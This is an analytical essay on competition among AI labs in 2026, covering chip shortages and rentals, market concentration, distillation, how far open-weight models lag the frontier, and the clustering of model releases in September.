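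New capacity also takes time to arrive. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* listed agreements for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and another 5 from Google and Broadcom. Less than 1 gigawatt of Amazon's share was due by the end of 2026, and the Google and Broadcom capacity would only begin to arrive in 2027, so Anthropic had to compete for existing capacity in the meantime.

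It is also hard to know how much of this investment would have happened with fewer labs. If Anthropic did not exist, many of its customers would probably pay OpenAI or Google instead, and those companies would order more chips. xAI is a better example of new capacity, because Elon Musk would probably not have spent the same money on data centres for OpenAI.

Chinese labs can add to the supply by using Huawei's Ascend chips, which leaves more Nvidia chips for everyone else. But Huawei's sites are still small by American standards. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the one in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2.

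### The shortage of early 2026

Existing chips become more expensive when labs raise money faster than anyone can build data centres. SemiAnalysis, which surveys the market and also arranges some rentals, found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A lab with a fixed budget could therefore rent 28 per cent fewer chips in March than in October. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year.

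Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. According to SemiAnalysis, the rush held back some supply for a while. Memory became so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres because they no longer expected to earn enough from them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year, still too little to meet demand.

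The number of labs was probably not the main cause of this, so it is weaker evidence than it looks for the view that more labs divide a limited supply. SemiAnalysis lists money raised by new labs as one source of demand, along with money raised by OpenAI and Anthropic, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, the popularity of open-weight models, and the generation of images and video. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

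Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had planned for usage and revenue to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, blamed this for the usage limits that had frustrated customers.

Small labs use too few chips to explain a shortage on this scale. A start-up that spends $1 billion on a year's computing power at the March price can rent about 49,000 H100s, or 0.3 per cent of the 16 million operating at the end of 2025. Ten such start-ups would use about 3 per cent. Even if OpenAI had received all of those chips, its computing power would have risen by only 28 per cent. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would have advanced about 13 per cent faster, provided it used the same share of its computing power for research. But the leaders would probably have had to share the chips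 with each other and with other users, so each would have gained much less.

A start-up can still slow a leading lab by hiring away its best researchers. But for chips, how the five largest labs divide the supply matters much more than whether there are ten or thirty small labs.

### Colossus 1

xAI shows how a lab can add computing power and later pass some of it to a competitor. It built its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, for its own models. In May 2026 its new owner, SpaceX, agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic. The site had over 220,000 Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI counts as about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That was about half of what xAI had at the end of 2025, and a quarter of what Anthropic had.

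The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount for the first two months, according to SpaceX's filing to go public (quoted in Willison 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion. The deal also covers part of Colossus 2, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

The deal gave Anthropic a data centre that might not have existed without xAI, while xAI could still grow. xAI kept most of Colossus 2, where it was training Grok 5, and planned to expand that site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* quotes SpaceX describing the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". The deal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that xAI's chips had been wasted on a weaker lab.

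The rental market weakens the argument that having many labs leaves chips with labs that use them poorly. Without merging, a lab that cannot make good use of its chips can earn more by renting them to one that can. SpaceX has since rented capacity to Google as well.

However, Anthropic planned to use Colossus 1 mainly to serve Claude subscribers, so the deal did not directly make a larger training run possible. It could still help research if Anthropic would otherwise have moved chips from research to customers. A rented site is less useful for a single very large training run than one a lab designed for the purpose, and a contract that either side can end in three months is risky for a project that might take longer.

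In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" that had appeared in recent weeks. In December, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported brokers' accounts of start-ups that may have committed to more servers than they could use. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Anthropic had handed back chips and SpaceX had cut its rents. Parekh also expects restrictions on Chinese companies to free more chips for American labs, at least in the short term.

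A new lab can rent an idle server without reducing the computing power available to others. The assumption of a fixed supply therefore fits the first half of 2026 much better than November. A few weeks of falling rents are not enough to tell how long the surplus will last, and the next popular product could use it up quickly.

### Two labs growing faster than the supply

A fixed supply may become a better description in a few years, because the two leaders are growing faster than the industry that supplies them. Epoch AI illustrates this with two labs that start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power, roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third each year. The table starts the world's supply at 100 units.

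| Years | World total | The two labs | Everyone else | The two labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% |

The two labs double their share of the world's computing power in about two and a half years and pass 80 per cent within five. The trend cannot continue for a sixth year, because they would then need more than the world had.

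Everyone else would still have almost 48 times as much computing power as at the start, but their supply would nearly triple in the first year and grow by only 28 per cent in the fifth. Smaller labs could therefore keep expanding, but more slowly than they do now, and their largest training runs would fall further and further behind the leaders'.

More recent figures suggest an even larger gap between the labs' growth and the world's. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on computing power was quadrupling every year and OpenAI's was tripling. Chips have usually become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so OpenAI's computing power would grow about 3.9-fold a year and Anthropic's about 5.2-fold. The world's computing power had grown 2.6-fold in the past year. If these rates continued, and both labs grew only as fast as OpenAI, together they would need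 more than the world's entire supply by the fourth year.

This calculation probably overstates their growth in 2026, when higher rents meant that each dollar bought less computing power. Spending also can't multiply at this rate for long. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and if it has begun to hand back chips, its growth may already be slowing.

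If the two labs came to use most of the world's computing power, they could keep growing at the same speed only if the whole industry did too. Epoch AI calculates that investment in chips and data centres would then have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion by 2029. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster. Otherwise the leading labs' computing power would grow more slowly, though labs could still improve their models with the chips they had.

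At the end of 2025, the five largest labs owned less than half of the world's AI chips, so a new competitor could expand without taking many from them. If two labs used 80 per cent of the chips, a third could reach their size only by taking chips from them or paying for new ones. The earlier break-even calculation would then fit the industry much better than it does today.

### Can many labs survive?

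Rivals' ability to pay for new models also affects whether the two leaders reach such a large share. Korinek and Vipra argue that the economics of AI may concentrate the industry in fewer firms, because developing a model costs a great deal but serving one more customer costs relatively little. If development costs $10 billion, a lab with 100 million paying customers needs $100 from each to recover that cost, while a lab with 10 million needs $1,000. Economists call this an economy of scale. Labs also benefit from economies of scope, because they can sell the same model to programmers, lawyers and schools.

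The larger lab can use its lower costs to charge less or to spend more on its next model, and either would attract more customers. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could eventually "tip" to one or a few companies. They also worry about companies that control several stages of production, such as Google, which designs chips, runs data centres and trains models. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, mostly from these companies, some of which also train competing models.

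In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the industry need not end up this way. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. The paper mainly responds to the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who make similar arguments about costs and add that the owner of a popular model collects more user data, which helps it improve the model.

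Goldstein and Salib first reply that high development costs don't create a monopoly if the market is large enough. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, compared with OpenAI's expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. But the $1 billion leaves out salaries and the experiments before the final run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's total research and development expenses in 2025 were $19 billion, more than its expected revenue. Goldstein and Salib answer that such losses probably come from investment in growth, and revenue has indeed risen very quickly since. Even so, their comparison greatly understates the cost of joining the leading group.

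They are more convincing about labs just behind the frontier. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. A lab that waits two years would then pay an eighth of the original price, but a lab that waits six months would still pay about 60 per cent, so the falling cost does not by itself make it cheap to follow the leader closely.

The saving is much larger if the follower also accepts a slightly worse model. Goldstein and Salib note that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If it takes a thousand times more, a model 90 per cent as good as the leader's would need only about 35 per cent as much computing power. With a six-month delay as well, it would cost about a fifth as much. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, which cost just over $5 million to train and clearly outperformed GPT-4, which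 had cost over $100 million to train. They acknowledge that the $5 million leaves out earlier research. Part of the saving comes from copying methods that the leaders have already paid to discover.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that user data will protect the leaders either. Labs now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. Good problems and simulated environments therefore matter more than the number of users. They accept that this could change if models have to learn practical jobs, such as an electrician's, from work in the real world.

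Once a factory with high fixed costs reaches capacity, it may be cheaper for another company to build the next one. Anthropic reached its capacity in early 2026, when it had too few chips to meet demand and had to limit customers' use. A shortage of chips can therefore help keep rivals in business, because even the most popular lab has to turn customers away. Customers also have different preferences. Some will pay for both Claude and ChatGPT if one is better at programming and the other at mathematics.

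Goldstein and Salib think the current level of concentration may be close to ideal for innovation, because a few leaders earn high profits for a short time before cheaper followers force them to improve. But in one of their scenarios for 2045, competition cuts the leaders' profit margins to about 1 per cent, so each of the four leading companies earns $10 trillion in revenue and keeps only $100 billion. If prices barely cover the cost of running a model, it's unclear how these companies would pay to develop the next one.

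They also accept that building the very best model is enormously expensive and that only about four companies do it. Korinek and Vipra could be right about those companies while Goldstein and Salib are right about the rest of the market. Dozens of labs could sell models as capable as the best ones of six months earlier, while two or three leaders used most of the world's chips. New labs selling such models would then take little computing power from the leaders.

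## Do the followers push the leaders or copy them?

Labs that sell models a few months behind the best ones may take few chips from the leaders, but they can affect how fast the leaders move. If a follower's cheap model is good enough to win customers, a leading lab may have to release its next model sooner. A follower may also discover a method that the leaders adopt. But followers that only copy bring existing abilities to more people without advancing the frontier, and they may leave the leaders with less money for the next model.

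Economists call it a spillover when one company benefits from knowledge that another paid for. Among AI labs, knowledge spreads through papers, job changes, released models and imitation. One form of imitation is distillation, in which a lab trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Three routes for a lab with a tenth of the computing power

Many followers have far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined three ways for a lab to make up for a tenfold gap: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, replicating the leaders' methods, or distilling their models. Only the first could take a follower past the leaders. A method closes the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. If both become twice as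 efficient, the leader still has ten times the follower's effective computing power.

A shortage of chips can push a lab to invent, as with DeepSeek's two methods described earlier. A small lab also loses less on a failed gamble than a lab whose training run is many times larger. But the leaders can run more experiments. Some inventions, including the transformer, also save proportionally more computation in larger models, so a leader that copies one may gain more than the small lab that invented it.

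The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably invent faster and points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models and reasoning models.

Copying a method is easier than inventing it, because a lab that knows the method works can skip much of the search. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, DeepSeek's R1, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

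Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would improve in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them from having to find out what works. The leaders can copy too, since they read other labs' papers, study open-weight models and hire researchers from smaller labs.

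Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising route, although the evidence is uneven. Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs raised their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, to levels that would otherwise have taken orders of magnitude more pre-training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the saving was only several-fold. Smaller models also kept less of R1's ability. R1 scored 72 per cent on GPQA, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 per cent.

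Broader comparisons also suggest that distillation reduces the resources needed for training several-fold. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training data, though distillation was only part of its training method. OpenAI distilled the smaller GPT-5 mini from a larger model, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to it only about 56 per cent of the time.

A lab can distil a rival's model without a huge amount of its output. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens that way.

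Distilled models may do worse in ordinary use than their benchmark scores suggest. To reason well about many kinds of problems, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning as well as distillation, and the follower must pay for that training. Leaders can also prevent followers from distilling their strongest models by keeping those models private.

Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold, but that the three routes together probably do not close it. If distillation made a follower four times as efficient, for example, the follower would still have the equivalent of only 40 per cent of the leader's computing power. Epoch AI says its evidence is limited and does not rule out a big algorithmic breakthrough that could let a small lab compete at the frontier.

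### How far behind open-weight models are

The strongest open-weight models mostly come from labs behind the frontier, so their lag roughly shows how far the followers trail. The four-month lag mentioned earlier is Epoch AI's average on the ECI for January to May 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

To calculate the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the best model available was not significantly better. An open-weight model can therefore count as having caught up even if its score is somewhat lower. If it must score higher than the closed model, the lag in early 2026 rises from four months to six. This stricter estimate seems closer to what most people would mean by being behind, since the average gap was 8 points, which the frontier would take about seven months to cover at 14 points a year.

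The increase from three months to four doesn't show that the leaders are pulling away, because the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second covers five months. The gap in points grew only slightly, from about 7 to 8.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a lag that grows by a day for every day without a new open-weight record. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. At launch, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, so these releases show no steady trend.

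Followers may trail by more in particular skills. In mid-2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well open-weight models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on short tasks, but matched only a Claude model almost seven months old on a simulated attack against a company network. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, between OpenAI's best models of March and April, and that the leaders had reached 171 by October.

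| Source | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills, open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills, open-weight models of April and June 2026 | 4–7 months |
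| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

GLM-5.3 also suggests that a lab can reach a new ability within months without training on the first model that had it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai probably could not distil it directly, though it may have learned from other models.

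Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap moves in cycles. A leading lab jumps ahead with an advance such as reasoning, then the others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open-weight models matched each era's first closed model in half the time it took in the era before. Catch-up times can shrink like this even if the average lag stays the same, because the leaders move on while the followers catch up. Three eras are too few to establish a trend.

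Copying explains a nearly constant lag more easily than independent research does. Under Gan's square-root rule, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power for research would advance at 32 per cent of the leader's pace. While the leader gained 14 points in a year, the follower would gain about 4, so the gap would grow by almost 10. Even with the λ of 0.2 that Sequeira and Neves found, the gap would grow by about 5 points a year. The actual gap grew by about one point between Epoch AI's two measurements.

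The comparison is rough, because some open-weight developers have more than a tenth of the leaders' computing power, and steps the leaders have already taken may be easier to repeat. But it suggests that followers get much of their progress from other labs, since a lab that copies the leader with a fixed delay moves as fast as the leader.

### A crowded leaderboard

The fullest data on whether labs catch up with their rivals comes from LM Arena, the leaderboard formerly run by LMSYS. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies LM Arena ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

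They looked at 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. For each category, they compared the new model's improvement with how far the old one had trailed the best rival:

improvement = β × gap + usual gain for that developer in that category + usual gain for everyone in that category and quarter + error

The catch-up coefficient, β, was 0.48. If a lab trailed by an extra 10 points in coding, its next top model would improve by an extra 4.8 points there, on top of the usual gains. The estimate was positive for 10 of the 12 developers, and the standard error of 0.117 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.71.

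Random error in the ratings can produce part of such a pattern. If a model's coding rating is too low by chance, the model appears to be behind, and its successor then appears to improve. To measure this effect, Raman and colleagues split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models separately on each. Chance alone produced a coefficient of about 0.10, far below 0.48. Their other checks gave estimates between 0.33 and 0.95.

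The labs caught up mainly in categories where they were weak, and less in those where a particular rival was unusually strong. If rivals push each other, a lab should respond to its rival's strengths, but a lab that fixed its own worst faults would produce much the same pattern with no rival at all. Catch-up was also strongest among weaker models, as one would expect if labs that are further behind have more to copy.

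Raman and colleagues also found that the rating gap between the leader and lower-ranked models shrank considerably between July 2024 and September 2026.

| Compared with the leader | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| 10th-ranked model | 53% |
| 20th-ranked model | 61% |
| 50th-ranked model | 66% |

Some of this could happen without any lab catching up, since the tenth-best of 300 models will usually be closer to the top than the tenth-best of 100. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold. Voters may also no longer be able to tell strong models apart on everyday questions. The best open-weight models did not gain on the leaders on the ECI, which uses harder tests.

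Customers have also spread across more developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the effective number of developers in use rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70 per cent of the traffic, so most users did not choose models far behind the frontier. But OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and most people who use Claude probably do so elsewhere.

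The labs have not all become alike. Raman and colleagues removed each lab's overall strength from its ratings to see what it was relatively good at. On average, the labs resembled each other almost exactly as much as they did when the ratings were shuffled at random. Some labs did resemble each other. Google's and Meta's models, for example, were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively good at following instructions. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of expectation in every quarter. The differences between categories grew at first but later shrank.

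Lasting differences between labs would make extra labs more useful as independent bets. But different strengths don't necessarily come from different methods. Two labs could train their models in the same way, with one using more coding data and the other more fiction.

As Raman and colleagues acknowledge, these results cannot show that competition caused the labs to converge, because competition and the models developed together. The results also do not show how fast the frontier would have risen with fewer labs.

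Their theoretical model doesn't fill this gap. In it, each developer maximises its average chance of beating a rival, minus the cost of its investment. Identical developers would therefore each invest the same amount whether there were two of them or twenty, because adding equally strong opponents doesn't change how much a small improvement raises that average chance.

### Cheap rivals and the leaders' profits

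Followers can affect the frontier without discovering anything if they take the leaders' customers. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly. They describe a fear that customers will treat models as interchangeable, which would be "disastrous for frontier lab margins", but they think the leaders' outlook is better than it first appears.

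The price differences can be very large. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, it calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro at $0.28.

Some people expect lower profits to reduce investment in new models, while others expect leaders to hurry because each lead makes money for a shorter time. A simple example shows how both could be right.

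Suppose a leading lab spends $10 billion on each new model, and each model improves on the last by the same amount. The lab earns $2.5 billion a month above running costs while its model is ahead, and $0.5 billion a month after a cheap follower matches it. If followers need 12 months to catch up, the lab has no reason to launch a new model after six, because the old one is still earning the full $2.5 billion. If followers need only six months, the lab does best to launch a new model every six months.

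But a lead brings in only $2 billion a month more than the lab would earn without one. If followers catch up in less than five months, the lead brings in less than the $10 billion the model cost, and the lab is better off if it stops developing new models.

| Time followers need to catch up | Most profitable time between models | Average monthly profit after development costs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | $1.7 billion |
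| 9 months | 9 months | $1.4 billion |
| 6 months | 6 months | $0.8 billion |
| 4 months | No new models | $0.5 billion |

Faster copying therefore speeds up progress at the frontier until the leader can no longer recover its costs, and then progress stops. Aghion and his co-authors found a similar upside-down U among British companies. The numbers here are invented, so the five-month limit can't be used to judge whether a real lag of four months is too short. A real lab that stopped would also lose customers to the other leader, which gives it a reason to continue even when a new model barely pays for itself.

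So far the leaders have not cut back. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on computing power was still growing several-fold a year in November 2026, even though open-weight models had been only months behind since at least 2023. One reason may be that cheap models do not yet replace the best ones in demanding work. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as analysing data and building interactive tools. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

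It is harder to tell whether followers have made the leaders move sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic would have reason to hurry even if they competed only with each other, so the pressure from a cheap Chinese model is difficult to separate from the pressure from a close American rival. A leader can also respond to cheap rivals without advancing faster, by lowering its prices or restricting access to models that others might distil.

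### If every lab published everything

If copying were instant, no lab could get ahead. Gan considers this case, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. In Gan's model, research then slows dramatically, even though one might expect sharing to speed it up.

The labs now share one frontier, so they all finish on the same date. A lab that works harder brings that date forward for its rivals too, so its chance of winning the commercial prize stays at one in three. This removes the contest for the prize, which made up most of the racing hurdle.

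Publication also makes each lab take full account of the danger it creates. The shared frontier depends on the labs' average research share, so when one of three labs does more research, everyone's finishing date and the total danger both change by a third as much as if all three had done more. The lab weighs a third of the benefit of finishing earlier against a third of the extra danger, and the thirds cancel out. Its racing hurdle therefore falls from 8.3 per cent a month to 0.25 per cent, the same as under a single rule for all the labs.

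| Three labs in Gan's model | Average research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Complete, immediate publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The labs slow down this much only because they expect racing to be extremely dangerous. Gan also averages the labs' research instead of adding it up, so three labs that share everything advance no faster than one lab with the same research share. But in the earlier illustration with a fixed stock of chips, full sharing recovered everything the labs lost by working separately. Open publication could therefore speed up frontier progress if labs did not fear a catastrophe and each contributed something new.

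Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of the ideal. The first is delay. A lab that waits four months to publish a method has a head start that, in Gan's model, would raise its chance of winning the prize against two equal rivals from 33 to 40 per cent, which would restore part of the reason to race.

Labs also keep much of their research private. An open-weight release lets others run and study a finished model, but it may not include the training data or the experiments that failed, and the model may not be the lab's best. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. In Epoch AI's data, gpt-oss-120b scores 9 points lower than GPT-5 on the ECI, a gap of about eight months of progress.

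Finally, Gan's model does not account for published findings reaching foreign rivals. If American labs agreed to publish everything, they would also help Chinese labs that had not agreed to share their own work. The American labs might then have a new reason to hurry if they feared losing their lead to China.

The followers currently publish much more than the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic can study what DeepSeek and Moonshot release while hiding their own best methods from each other, so the contest between the two leaders continues. The followers may not stay open, because a lab that hopes to take the lead has more to lose by giving its best model away. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba had begun to move towards closed releases, while Baidu had moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward" in 2024,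 but Meta released Muse Spark in 2026 without its weights.

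## What the model releases of 2026 show

The three views lead to different predictions about a year like 2026, in which many labs released models only months behind the best. If rivalry sets the pace, the frontier should rise faster as more labs come close to it. If labs divide scarce chips and people, the frontier should rise more slowly. If a few leaders set the pace, the other labs should release many models but rarely beat the best existing one. The year best fits the third prediction, although rivalry between closely matched labs could also explain the leaders' large gains in the autumn.

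### Who released what

The table lists the main releases. The dates up to August come from Epoch AI, and the later ones from company announcements and news reports. "Record" marks a model that had the highest ECI score when it came out. Muse models come from Meta, Grok from xAI, Inkling from Thinking Machines and Nemotron from Nvidia. Among the Chinese models, Kimi comes from Moonshot, GLM from Z.ai and Qwen from Alibaba.

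| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Other Western labs | Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | – | – | – | – | Kimi K2.5 |
| February | GPT-5.3 Codex (record) | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 | GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen 3.5 |
| March | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro (record) | – | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | – | MiniMax-M2.7, Qwen 3.6 Plus |
| April | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro (record) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemma 4 | Muse Spark, Grok 4.3, Mistral Medium 3.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 |
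| May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | Qwen 3.7 Max |
| June | – | Claude Fable 5 (record), Sonnet 5 | – | Nemotron 3 Ultra | MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Grok 4.5, Muse Spark 1.1, Inkling | Kimi K3 |
| August | – | – | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Muse Spark 1.2, Grok 4.6 | Qwen 3.8 Max, new DeepSeek V4-Pro |
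| September | GPT-6 Astra (record), GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Muse Spark 1.3 | – |
| October and November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 (record) | Gemini 4 | – | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Counting models exaggerates the pace, since a lab often releases several sizes at once. A fairer measure is the number of days on which a lab released at least one model that Epoch AI later scored. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together had 18 such release days in 2024 and 28 in 2025. They had 19 in the first eight months of 2026, about the same rate as in 2025.

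The other labs together had 26 release days in 2024, 22 in 2025, and 32 in the first eight months of 2026, about twice the earlier rate. So until the end of August, the extra releases came from the followers, while the leaders kept releasing at their earlier rate.

The three leaders had seven release days in September, compared with an average of between two and three a month earlier in the year. After the first week's launches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI followed on 22 September with GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came out on consecutive days at the end of the month. Last Week in AI (2026), a newsletter, described most of these as mid-tier or cheaper models that the two companies promoted for their price and safeguards.

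### The first week of September

Anthropic was the first to release a model, Claude Fable 5.1, on Tuesday 1 September. It also released Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with fewer safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Fable 5.1 cost about 25 per cent less than Fable 5 for typical work, according to Anthropic figures reported in *Claude Fable and Mythos trim the verbiage*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

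On Wednesday, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both companies advertised improvements in programming and agent tasks. On Thursday, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Horizon, a family of open models.

OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI gave businesses access first so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems, because Astra had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. Five days later, in *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), called Astra the world's most intelligent model.

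Independent results were closer, with Astra and Fable 5.1 level on Artificial Analysis's main index. On one of the tests behind such rankings, which requires models to answer questions about long professional documents, Astra scored 33.2 per cent and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 26.2 per cent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5.1 also scored below OpenAI's older July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 28.2 per cent.

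CNBC interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the day of the launch. According to IT Home's Chinese summary of CNBC's report, Altman said that all the labs were releasing new versions faster, and that part of the recent burst was due to everybody coming back from their summer holidays.

Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame's business school, told CNBC that the timing was no coincidence, because the labs were competing for customers' budgets and wanted to show developers that they were moving at least as fast as their rivals. Noah Faro, who leads technology at the start-up Farsight, said a lab might learn of a competitor's plans by watching how much cloud computing capacity is available, since the labs all rent from the same few suppliers, and by listening to gossip, which travels fast in the industry.

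Some business users found the releases tiring. Zhen Lu, who runs the cloud company Runpod, told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem, though he was excited by the new models. Suresh Vasudevan of Clockwork Systems said his company might test only five of the ten models it wanted to compare for a task, because each test uses computing power it needs for other work. He also found the new models so strong that it was hard to tell which were real leaps.

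Labs were already releasing models within days of each other before 2026. In September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and the research institute AI2 had all released models within several days, and remarked that such weeks had become almost humdrum.

When many labs release models, some releases are likely to fall on the same day by chance. Between January and August 2026, two labs released scored models on the same day six times, including OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 February and OpenAI and Meta on 9 July. If the 51 release days were spread at random over the eight months, chance would produce about five such pairs on average, or nearly seven if labs release only on working days. The six pairs are therefore no evidence that labs were timing their launches to match.

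The September week is harder to explain by chance. At their release rates from January to August, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would all release models within three working days of each other less than once in a hundred eight-month periods. The launches probably had a common cause, which may have been rivalry, as Abbasi thinks, or just the end of the holidays, as Altman suggested.

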